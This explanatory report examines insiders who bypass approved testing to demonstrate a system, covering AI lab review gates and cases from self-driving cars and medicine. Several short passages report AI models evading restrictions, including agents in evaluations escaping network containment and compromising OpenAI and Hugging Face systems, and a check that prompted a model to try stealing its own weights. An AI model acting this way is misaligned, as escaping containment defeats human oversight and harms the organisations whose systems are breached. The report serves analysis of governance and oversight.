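# Insiders Who Bypass Sanctioned Testing to Demonstrate an AI System's Capability

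## What counts as an unsanctioned trial, and how AI labs decide a model is ready

Organisations that work with risky technology usually want someone to approve a test before it happens, whether it's a hospital testing a new treatment, an air force testing a new aircraft or an AI company testing a new model. Sometimes an insider runs the test without that approval.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer has spent a year on a system and believes it is ready. The reviewers have had the file for six weeks and keep asking for more data. The engineer has a working login, and a director is visiting on Thursday. One good run in front of the director would probably settle the argument, so the engineer demonstrates the system without waiting for the reviewers. The run goes well and the director likes it. The engineer has stolen nothing, wants the organisation to succeed, and may be right that the system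 is ready.

An insider, such as this engineer, is any employee, contractor, executive or partner company with legitimate access to the system. The reviewers were deciding whether to allow sanctioned testing, which means trials that someone with the authority to do so has approved in advance, within stated limits. Their decision is a review gate, a point at which a system may go no further until a named person or body approves. An unsanctioned trial is one that an insider runs before that approval or outside its limits. For example, if a board approves a test on ten staff and an insider runs it on a thousand customers, the trial is unsanctioned.

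The engineer wanted to prove that the system was ready, but a single run cannot do that. Proving readiness takes evidence that a system works reliably and safely enough for a stated use, not just that it can work once. A system that fails in 1% of runs will get through a single demonstration 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, the engineer would need about 300 independent runs. Some failures that AI companies worry about are much rarer. In its April 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that the company monitored. At that rate, it would take roughly 30,000 responses or more to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once.

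OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. The engineer's run likewise shows the director that the system can do the task, but it provides very little evidence of how often the system will fail.

### Three tests for classifying a case

Rogue employees, reckless companies and badly run experiments differ in who had the authority to approve the trial, whether the insider knew that approval was missing, and whether the aim was to show capability. Accounts of these episodes tend to lump the three together.

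The authority to approve a trial has to rest with a person or a body, which can be hard to identify. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential decision at an AI company should have an identifiable owner and be recorded before anyone acts on it. A missing approval is easy to spot at a company that works this way, but not every company publishes enough for an outsider to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for reporting on its governance structure, because it had described the stages of its process without enough detail on which bodies took part. A trial also fails the authority test if the wrong person approved it, as when a team leader tells an engineer to go ahead but the decision belonged to a safety board.

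An unsanctioned trial is a deliberate bypass if the insider knows that approval is missing. Someone whose manager wrongly told them that the board had approved the trial has run an unsanctioned trial by mistake. An insider who suspects that approval is missing and deliberately avoids asking is harder to classify. It seems fair to treat that person as knowing, since avoiding the question mostly makes sense for someone who expects the answer to be no.

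The insider's aim must be to show that the system works or is ready, whether to a boss, a customer, the reviewers or the public. A case still counts if the insider also has other motives, such as meeting a launch deadline or earning a bonus.

| Kind of case | Did the holder of authority approve? | Did those responsible know approval was missing? | Was the aim to show capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
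| An individual's bypass | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company or partner skips its own review | No | Yes, among managers; junior staff may not | Yes, often alongside commercial aims |
| A company skips a regulator's review | The company did, the regulator did not | Yes, unless the company misread the law | Yes, often alongside commercial aims |
| An approved test with poor safeguards | Yes | Nothing was missing | Often |
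| Theft or sabotage (excluded) | No | Yes | No |

The table deliberately omits whether the trial went well. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision, not the outcome, and the same rule applies here. The engineer's Thursday run would be an unsanctioned trial whether it went well or badly.

The hardest distinction to draw is between an individual's bypass and a company skipping its own review, because companies act through individuals. The company is skipping its own review if the chain of command ordered the trial or knowingly allowed it. In that case, the engineer who ran the trial had the company's permission, and a control designed to catch rogue engineers would not have helped.

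A company can bypass a regulator's review only if the regulator has the power to refuse approval, and for AI models such regulators are still mostly lacking. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols before testing starts. The rules for AI companies are looser. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced AI models, require developers to describe how they manage risk and then follow that description. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that the laws set no minimum standard for the description. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders can ask, warn or publish at most labs, but cannot stop anything. Most AI cases will therefore concern approval requirements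 that a company set for itself.

An approved test with poor safeguards can look worse to outsiders than an unapproved test. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is strong evidence that the containment was weak. No human directed the individual steps, and nothing in Rosenbacke and colleagues' account suggests that an employee ran the evaluations without permission, so the incident is no evidence that insiders bypass reviews.

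Theft and sabotage are easy to exclude by definition. Delaney and colleagues define insider threats as employees or contractors with privileged access who misuse internal models, maliciously modify them or take them out of the company. An engineer who runs an unapproved test to demonstrate a model's capability does none of these things. But a security team can't tell from the log why someone started an unapproved run, so at first the engineer may look the same as a thief.

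### The gates a model passes on the way to release

Each lab has its own approval steps and changes them often. A typical model goes through training, internal deployment, capability and safety evaluation, release review, a limited test and public launch, roughly in that order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups these stages into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The stages overlap a good deal, since labs evaluate early versions of a model while they are still training it.

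Safety requirements on training itself, rather than on release, are fairly new. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, proposing structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may continue. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a reason for applying requirements earlier: risks are now emerging during development itself.

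An unsanctioned trial at this stage would probably look like ordinary research. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many other research jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. A researcher who restarted one of those jobs early to show that a method worked would be running an unsanctioned trial, as the engineer did.

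The next stage is internal deployment, when a lab's own staff or systems start using the model before, or without, public release. This stage can be long. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is an unusually well-described example of a gate before internal use. With earlier models, staff could use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic held the first usable version of Mythos Preview back for 24 hours from internal tools in which a model acts on its own, such as its coding agent, and only a small group could run it. A team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including replaying a week of real internal coding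 requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation, and the company then lifted the block. The first early version became available to staff on 24 February 2026.

An engineer who connected a new version to the coding agent would have been following normal practice with the previous model but breaking a rule with this one, so classifying a trial requires knowing which gates existed that day. Anthropic later found that the 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviours, which came to light only when staff used the model under monitoring. This supports engineers' complaint that reviews miss things, but an insider who runs a trial out of sight may well lack the monitoring that caught the problems here.

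Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs a set of scalable tests, with score levels fixed in advance that suggest the model may have reached a more dangerous tier. It also gathers evidence from human experts and sometimes from outside evaluators. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for continued development and internal use. It records its reasoning, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions are limits in the sense defined above. An insider could break them by connecting the model to a live system that the evaluators never considered, or by demonstrating a version without its safeguards, if the lab's access rules allow them to run one.

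Release review is the most formal check. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021 to review models before release. In an October 2023 statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". Staff at both companies prepare documents for the DSB on how they have identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then separately reviews the product built on the model. According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Insiders may be tempted to avoid such reviews by saying that a small trial isn't a release.

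That argument is most plausible for the limited test, where a lab lets a restricted group outside the company use the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access (where users reach the model only through the developer's servers) among the options. Microsoft ran a limited preview of Bing Chat, its search chatbot, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At this stage, an unsanctioned trial could mean starting before the release review is finished, as reportedly happened when GPT-4 was tested in India, or giving access to more users than were approved.

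Public launch is the hardest stage at which to bypass testing, because anyone can see what is on sale. The risk continues after launch because labs keep updating their models. OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated version, and an insider could still switch some users to a version that nobody has checked. Internal deployment and the limited test look like more likely places for an unsanctioned trial, since insiders there already have a working model and few outsiders are watching.

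### Why nobody knows how common these trials are

Evidence on unsanctioned trials comes from several kinds of sources. Accident investigators and courts have documented individual cases in detail. Former employees have testified, and journalists have reported what they said. Researchers have surveyed workers about breaking rules, run experiments on risky decisions, and built formal models of why demonstrations persuade people. Companies publish policies and sometimes audits.

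Almost all of the evidence omits trials that succeed quietly or are never discovered, because they leave no record. Cases are recorded because something crashed, someone complained or the insider boasted, which distorts any count. Suppose insiders run 100 unsanctioned trials and five cause harm. If investigators learn of all five harmful trials but only five of the 95 harmless ones, half of the ten recorded cases are harmful, when the true share is 5%. The record also doesn't show that there were 100 trials. Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people directly, but they depend on people admitting what they did.

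AI labs are especially hard for outsiders to monitor. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment generates none of the complaints and news stories that appear when public products go wrong. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, where they could not have seen an engineer's private demonstration. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models. They want developers to disclose who has access, which uses they prohibit and how staff report incidents, which is roughly what an outsider would need to know to recognise a bypass.

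Delaney and colleagues come closest to proposing a count. They want labs to report every instance of employees or contractors violating security protocols, "whether or not malicious intent was established", which would include people like the engineer. They also recommend sending this material to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of a lab's defences could help a malicious insider. That precaution is sensible, but it means the public might not learn the number even if every lab complied.

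Labs can search their own records for past incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed its 2026 incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 of its evaluation transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. To find unsanctioned trials the same way, a lab would have to compare its logs of who ran which model with a list of approved runs.

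## Case reports from self-driving vehicles

Companies test self-driving vehicles on public roads, where outsiders are more likely to notice a trial than in an AI lab. Other drivers see the cars, police respond to crashes, and the cars log what their sensors detected. Even so, the clearest case in this industry of an individual bypassing sanctioned testing took seven years to reach the news.

### Google's forbidden routes

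In 2011, Google's self-driving project, which later became the company Waymo, kept its test cars off certain routes. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project's hardware development, changed the software so he could take the cars on those routes anyway. Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, was on paternity leave when Levandowski made the change, and the two men had a shouting match when Taylor found out. Levandowski said he could only show Taylor why his approach was necessary by taking a ride with him. Both men were still furious when they set off in a self-driving Prius.

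Charles Duhigg reported the incident in the *New Yorker* in October 2018, and The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018) quotes his account at length. On the freeway, the Prius passed an on-ramp and boxed in a Toyota Camry that needed to merge. A human driver could easily have slowed down to let the Camry in, but Google's software wasn't prepared to do so, and the two cars sped on side by side. The Camry's driver jerked onto the right shoulder, veered back, apparently to avoid a guardrail, and spun across the freeway into the median. Levandowski, in the Prius's safety driver's seat, swerved sharply to miss the Camry. The swerve injured Taylor's spine so badly that he eventually needed several operations.

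The two men did not go back to see whether the Camry's driver was hurt. Neither they nor other Google executives made inquiries with the authorities, and nobody told the police that self-driving software had contributed to the crash. Levandowski later defended the episode as an invaluable source of data and emailed colleagues a video of it under the subject line "Prius vs. Camry." According to Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case Really Was Terrible*, Google did not punish him. He kept his leadership role and continued to take cars on unofficial routes.

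Under Levandowski's defence, no result could have counted against him, since a smooth ride would have proved his point and a crash supplied useful data. He told Duhigg that for someone whose job is to advance technology, "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern", because nobody learns anything from a car left in the driveway. He is partly right, since developers have to test on real roads at some point. But Google could have collected the same data on an approved route with a driver ready to make room for merging cars, and the person in the Camry had not agreed to take part.

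Much of the story relies on sources Duhigg did not name. One executive recalled the shouting, "people with knowledge of events that day" described what happened on the freeway, and former executives said the project had more than a dozen accidents, at least three of them serious. Salon's *Google engineer triggered self-driving car accident that went unreported* (2018) quotes Duhigg as saying that Google refused to show him the video or give the exact date and place. A Google spokesperson called the Camry crash "an unfortunate single-car accident in which another car failed to yield to traffic" and said that safety was the company's highest priority. Google and Duhigg's sources agree that a Camry crashed near a Google car but disagree about who was to blame. In the statements that Salon quotes, Google did not dispute the changed software or Taylor's injury.

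The case clearly meets the criteria of knowledge and aim. Levandowski had to alter the software to get past the restriction, so he knew about it, and he took Taylor out to prove a point. Authority is less certain, because the published accounts don't identify who decided which routes were allowed. If the decision was Taylor's, his getting into the car was hardly advance approval within stated limits, though it might look like consent. He joined the ride in the middle of an argument, and Levandowski had changed the software while Taylor was away. It seems fair to call this an individual's bypass.

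The later drives are harder to classify because Google arguably allowed Levandowski to ignore its routes once other executives knew about the crash and left him in charge. That would make these drives a case of a company skipping its own review.

California did not require companies to report self-driving collisions until 2014. Even that rule might not have covered the Camry incident, because the two cars apparently never touched. A former senior Google executive told Duhigg that Google cars had many times caused incidents by driving erratically, without hitting anyone. Reporting rules also depend on companies being candid, and California regulators decided that Cruise had not been candid after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

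Merging was still a problem for Levandowski seven years later, when he ran a demonstration that needed no employer's approval. In October 2018, he crossed the United States in a Prius fitted with a driver-assistance system from his new company, Pronto. The company said the car drove from San Francisco to New York without human intervention, apart from stops for fuel and rest. A frame-by-frame review of Pronto's time-lapse video in KQED's *Anthony Levandowski* found that the car sped repeatedly and stayed in the left lane for very long stretches. At one merge in California, it braked to 17 mph on the freeway to avoid a slow truck. A Pronto spokesman said the team had chosen the left lane to reduce the number of merges and "maximize the chances of achieving this amazing milestone". The drive was an achievement, but it was weak evidence of readiness because Pronto had arranged it to avoid the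 situations its system handled worst.

### Uber in San Francisco

Between those two drives, Levandowski headed Uber's self-driving programme. On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the test permit that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it needed. The DMV told Uber that day to stop. Uber refused, arguing that the permit rules covered only cars that could drive without a person monitoring them, which its cars could not. A week later, the DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

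The trial was short but produced safety problems. One car ran a red light, according to Fortune (2018), which calls Uber "sometimes misleading" about its programme and its failures. Uber blamed the human driver, but the *New York Times* later reported, based on internal documents, that the car had been driving itself. Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death* also mentions flaws in how the cars behaved around cyclists.

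Uber's managers approved the San Francisco runs and defended them in public, so it was the company, not an employee acting without its approval, that skipped the regulator's review. On the first morning, Uber could perhaps claim to have read the law differently from the DMV. After the DMV's order, Uber knew that the regulator had not approved the runs, but it continued them anyway. Uber wanted to show that its cars could carry the public, though it also wanted to start a business in its home city.

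### The death in Tempe

Arizona had no comparable permit requirement, so Uber could test self-driving cars there without applying first. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

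The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, switching between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

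The car still did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for any emergency that needed sharp braking. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the human operator was supposed to take over. Uber told investigators that it worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the system was designed to brake hard only if doing so would avoid the crash completely. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

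Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a favourable result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

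The only remaining safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Some employees warned managers that a lone operator might stop paying attention. In *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride*, Matousek quotes an Uber spokesperson as saying that the second employee had been there to collect feedback, not to ensure safety. The NTSB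 found that the second person had nonetheless served as an extra pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver of their duties.

Uber also had good reason to know that operators were using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, fired nine and retrained the rest. The true number was probably higher, because supervisors rarely checked footage from the cameras inside the cars, usually only after someone reported a possible violation.

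The weaknesses in Uber's safety management help to classify the case, because an engineer who wanted to weaken the braking had no independent safety reviewer to bypass. The self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was responsible both for running the tests and for judging whether they were too dangerous.

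Tempe was therefore an approved test with poor safeguards. Uber had chosen the route, allowed night driving and decided to use one operator. Vasquez broke a company rule, but she was watching television and not trying to demonstrate anything, so her conduct does not meet the criterion of aim. She also could not have taken the car on a forbidden route, as Levandowski did, because Uber's software could not be engaged away from mapped roads. Such a restriction can stop an operator but may not stop an engineer who can edit the software.

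### The warning and the chief executive's ride

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations who was leaving for another job, emailed the company's leaders about the dangers. The email was 890 words long, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Gizmodo reported that it went to Eric Meyhofer, who led the self-driving unit, to Jon Thomason, the unit's vice president of software, and to five other executives and lawyers. The news site The Information published the email that December.

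SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes Miller as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He also complained that the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles. The two figures are roughly consistent. Uber's total test mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to over three million by the crash, or around 330,000 miles a month. At Miller's rate, that would mean about 22 hits a month, some of which presumably left no damage.

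In the email, Miller also criticised the training and vetting of operators. According to Smart Cities Dive, he complained that the company had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk. He recommended putting a second operator back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Uber did so when it resumed testing in December 2018. A second operator in the passenger seat would probably have noticed a colleague watching television, but nobody can know whether that person would have seen Herzberg in time.

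Uber's leaders had only five days to act on Miller's email before the crash, although employees had raised the single-operator problem months earlier. Miller could give them the evidence but apparently could not stop the cars himself. After the crash, Uber created a process that lets any employee in the unit report a concern and request that testing stop.

Meanwhile, the unit was planning an April 2018 test ride to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had considered closing it after he took over in 2017. The *New York Times*, citing unnamed people familiar with the Phoenix operation, reported that the Arizona team saw his visit as "a critical opportunity to demonstrate their progress" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2018). The team wanted the ride to go without human intervention.

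Uber would have found it hard to guarantee a ride without an intervention. It was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions, and the actual figure was one to three miles, according to Miller's email. If interventions happened at random every 13 miles on average, a car would have about a 42% chance of completing Uber's 11.2-mile Tempe loop without one. At one every three miles, the chance would be about 2%. The team could improve those odds by making the car better, choosing an easier route, or changing what the car reacted to.

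Business Insider reported in November 2018 that some engineers felt pressure to do the last of these. Its reporters spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. Staff talked about "Dara's ride", and Meyhofer liked to say that the unit needed to "sizzle". In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a large demonstration planned for the end of the following year. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency. A few weeks after that, they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

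Khosrowshahi's ride may well have added to the pressure on Uber's engineers, but it is far from established that anyone disabled the automatic braking to give him a smooth ride. The engineers gave a safety reason in their email. They said that a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers who weren't paying attention, and that the safety driver should already have reacted to a real threat. That fits what Uber later told the NTSB about false alarms. Braking hard for obstacles that aren't there is both dangerous and unpleasant for passengers, so an engineer could have wanted the change for either reason or both. The document about bad experiences also concerned the public demonstration, not Khosrowshahi's ride.

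Employees also blamed bonuses paid for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them. It conceded in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", since counting miles driven without human help can discourage operators from taking over.

Khosrowshahi's ride never took place on public roads, because Uber grounded the fleet after Herzberg's death. If the employees are right, preparing for the demonstration made ordinary testing more dangerous months before the ride was due, so a rule that covered only the ride would not have prevented that danger.

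### TuSimple's driverless truck

On 22 December 2021, TuSimple, a company developing self-driving trucks, completed a demonstration in which one of its heavy trucks drove about 80 miles between Tucson and Phoenix with nobody on board. TuSimple planned and publicised the run itself, so no individual was bypassing the company. Arizona's rules permitted driverless testing, and TuSimple said it had coordinated with the state's transport department and police.

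Whether TuSimple took its own safety process seriously is more disputed. A safety engineer it had dismissed sued, alleging that the company retaliated against him for raising safety concerns, and TuSimple contested the claim. The lawsuit alone cannot establish that managers skipped the company's own review by overriding a required safety sign-off to keep the December run on schedule.

Those 80 miles without incident were too few to reveal much about rare failures. Less than four months later, another TuSimple truck, this one with people on board, veered across a highway near Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. According to an internal report that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained, someone in the cab had re-engaged the system without restarting it properly, and the truck then executed a left-turn command that was about two and a half minutes old. TuSimple attributed the April 2022 crash to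 human error and said it had added an automatic check. Human error did contribute, but software that executes an outdated steering command at highway speed is badly designed. The crash seems to have happened during an approved test with poor safeguards.

### Evidence about cause and motive

Investigators were much better placed to explain how the Tempe crash happened than why Uber had set up the car that way. They had sensor logs, video from inside the car and phone records. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* describes more than 400 pages of evidence that the NTSB released before its final hearing. Investigators could also compare the crash with a simulation Uber ran using software from September 2018, in which the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

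An attentive operator, Volvo's automatic braking or Uber's later software would each probably have prevented her death, so which failure counts as the cause is partly a matter of convention. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and safety culture among the contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, so this ordering is not a verdict on who was most at fault.

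The NTSB recorded the reasons Uber gave for each decision, but its findings do not mention the chief executive's ride. Journalists reported the ride, relying mostly on employees who spoke after the fatal crash, when they had reasons to blame their managers or defend their own work. The employees' accounts also differed. Some told Business Insider that leaders wanted Khosrowshahi to think the car was further along than it was, while others described less deliberate mistakes by teams that did not know what other teams had switched off. Documents written before the crash are better evidence, but Business Insider quotes none that links the braking decision to his ride. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Khosrowshahi later used those words to staff. He was admitting fault, but the remark is little evidence of anyone's motive.

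By contrast, the evidence about the 2011 Google ride is stronger on motive than on the crash itself. Levandowski's aim is fairly clear from what he reportedly told Taylor before they got into the car. But there is no public investigation of the crash to compare with what Duhigg's sources said, and Google has refused to release the video.

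## Case reports from medicine, aviation and the military

The driver of the Camry had no say in Levandowski's experiment, whereas a surgeon can ask a patient for consent. By 1969, American researchers with federal grants also needed a committee's approval before trying an experimental device on a patient. In April of that year, a surgeon in Houston implanted the first total artificial heart with the patient's signed consent but without seeking the committee's approval.

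### Denton Cooley and the artificial heart

Michael DeBakey, a heart surgeon and president of Baylor College of Medicine, ran a federally funded programme to develop an artificial heart. Domingo Liotta, an Argentinian surgeon, built pumps in the programme's laboratory. The team had already succeeded with a simpler pump that assisted a failing left ventricle. It had tested that pump on hundreds of animals before using it in patients in 1966. By September 1968, the team had a two-chambered pump that could replace the whole heart.

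In *Dr. DeBakey's statement to Executive Committee*, DeBakey (1969) told Baylor's trustees that the team had put the new pump into seven calves. Four died on the operating table. Two survived for about 12 and 8 hours, but they could not stand and their kidneys did not work. The pump ran for 44 hours in the last calf, but DeBakey described that animal as "essentially a cadaver" from the start.

Denton Cooley, another Baylor surgeon, had begun transplanting hearts in 1968 and was short of donors. He wanted a pump that could keep a patient alive until a heart became available. DeBakey said that Cooley approached Liotta first, but the Associated Press (2019) reports that Liotta, frustrated by DeBakey's caution, took the device to Cooley. DeBakey's grant paid Liotta's salary. According to DeBakey, Liotta told investigators that he knew he was doing wrong and had discussed it only with his wife,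 because he expected DeBakey to refuse.

*Stolen Heart* (Miller, 2023) recounts that Liotta took three pumps from the laboratory on the night of 3 April 1969. An engineer from Rice University, which was DeBakey's partner in the programme, had built a control unit for Cooley in his spare time. On the morning of the operation, Cooley asked the head of the Rice project to let the engineer run the unit. According to DeBakey, the project head refused because Cooley admitted that he did not have DeBakey's permission, and because testing the pump would take more than 24 hours.

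The patient, Haskell Karp, was a 47-year-old printing estimator who had survived four heart attacks. He had at first refused a transplant, so Cooley planned to cut away the damaged part of his heart. When that repair failed on 4 April, Cooley removed the heart and implanted the pump. It supported Karp for about 64 hours, until a donor heart arrived from Massachusetts. Karp died of pneumonia complicated by kidney failure on 8 April, about 32 hours after the transplant.

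Witnesses disagreed about whether the pump contributed to Karp's death. Bell (1974) summarises their testimony in *Karp v. Cooley*, the federal appeals court's opinion in the family's lawsuit. The pathologist thought shock or pneumonia was more likely than the pump to have caused the kidney failure. A cardiologist said that the pump had damaged some of Karp's blood and that this explained part of the failure. DeBakey saw the same pattern of organ damage in Karp as in the calves, though he was hardly neutral.

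#### What Karp agreed to

Karp signed a form, written specially for him, that covered the repair, the mechanical heart and the transplant. Cooley testified that he told Karp nobody had used the device in a human. He also told Karp that the team had kept a calf alive on it for more than forty hours. If that was the 44-hour calf, Karp heard how long the experiment lasted but not what condition the animal was in. Cooley admitted that they had not discussed how many animals had received the pump or whether it had harmed them.

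Karp's wife, Shirley, said that Cooley had promised a donor heart was available and that the machine would be needed for only thirty minutes. According to the trial court's opinion, *Karp v. Cooley* (S.D. Tex. 1972), she also described him as insistent and very impatient for a signature. But Karp's rabbi testified that Karp understood he might receive a mechanical heart and was "proud" to be the first. Karp probably did agree to the device, without knowing that every calf had died. A patient who accepts a risk can't easily inspect the laboratory's records, and checking them for him was a large part of the committee's purpose.

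#### The emergency defence

Cooley's defence was that Karp was dying and a doctor must do what he can. The medical testimony supports his claim that Karp was dying. When Karp reached the operating room, the anaesthesiologist found him pale, sweating and struggling to breathe, and believed he was about to die. The pathologist who examined the heart Cooley removed thought Karp would have died within hours without the operation.

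That is good evidence of an emergency on the afternoon of 4 April, but Cooley and Liotta had been preparing for months. Cooley first raised the pump with Karp about a week before the operation. Baylor's committee had sent its guidelines on human experiments to the whole faculty the previous November, so Cooley had time to ask the committee to approve the pump for emergency use. It would probably have refused, given the results in calves.

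DeBakey argued that Cooley should have appealed for a donor before operating. The Karps' televised appeal did produce a heart within about a day, but a man with an artificial heart probably attracted more attention than an ordinary patient on a waiting list would have.

#### The inquiries and the lawsuit

Rumours about the pump's origin began before Karp died, according to Time's *Transplants*, and the National Heart Institute asked whether its money had paid for the work. Cooley insisted that he and Liotta had designed the pump themselves. In *Nothing Like a Good Feud to Spark Competition*, Joseph Coselli, a surgeon who trained under both Cooley and DeBakey, describes some real differences, such as the different valves Cooley had bought and a slightly changed outflow tract. But Baylor's technicians testified that they had built 15 or 16 apparently identical pumps and that three were missing.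 Baylor's inquiry concluded that the two men had taken the device and implanted it without the committee's consent.

Baylor dismissed Liotta. It then asked its staff to agree in writing to seek ethics approval before experimenting on people, and Cooley was the only one of more than 1,300 who refused. He resigned and went on to have great success at the Texas Heart Institute. Miller reports that the county medical society and the American College of Surgeons both censured him. Coselli writes instead that the College and the National Heart Institute each concluded that a physician should do whatever is reasonable to save a life in an emergency. Miller is more likely to be right about the censure, because he published his account in the College's bulletin.

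The Karps lost their malpractice suit against Cooley, but the judgment does little to clear him of bypassing review, because the court was not deciding whether he had needed Baylor's permission. Texas law required an expert to testify about what a reasonable doctor would have told the patient. None of the nine physicians who testified did so, and DeBakey refused to serve as the family's expert.

Cooley knew he lacked approval and wanted to show that the pump could work in a person, so this was a case of an individual bypassing sanctioned testing, even if he also wanted to save Karp. He demonstrated that a machine could replace a human heart for 64 hours, but one dying patient could not show whether people would recover afterwards, or how often the pump would ruin their organs. *Tissue Engineering and Regenerative Medicine*, a review of the field, notes that a later device, the Jarvik-7, kept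 its first patient alive for 112 days in the 1980s, and that doctors now use artificial hearts as a bridge to transplant, as Cooley intended. In one series of modern patients, 24% still died while on the device.

### William Halford's herpes vaccine

Reviewers can do little about a trial they don't know is happening, as a case in Illinois showed. William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University who was not a physician, had created a live, weakened herpes virus that he believed could work as a vaccine. In the summer and autumn of 2013, he injected it into at least eight people with herpes at a Holiday Inn Express and a Crowne Plaza near his laboratory, KFF Health News reported in *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S.* Neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor an institutional review board, the committee that vets research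 on people, oversaw the injections.

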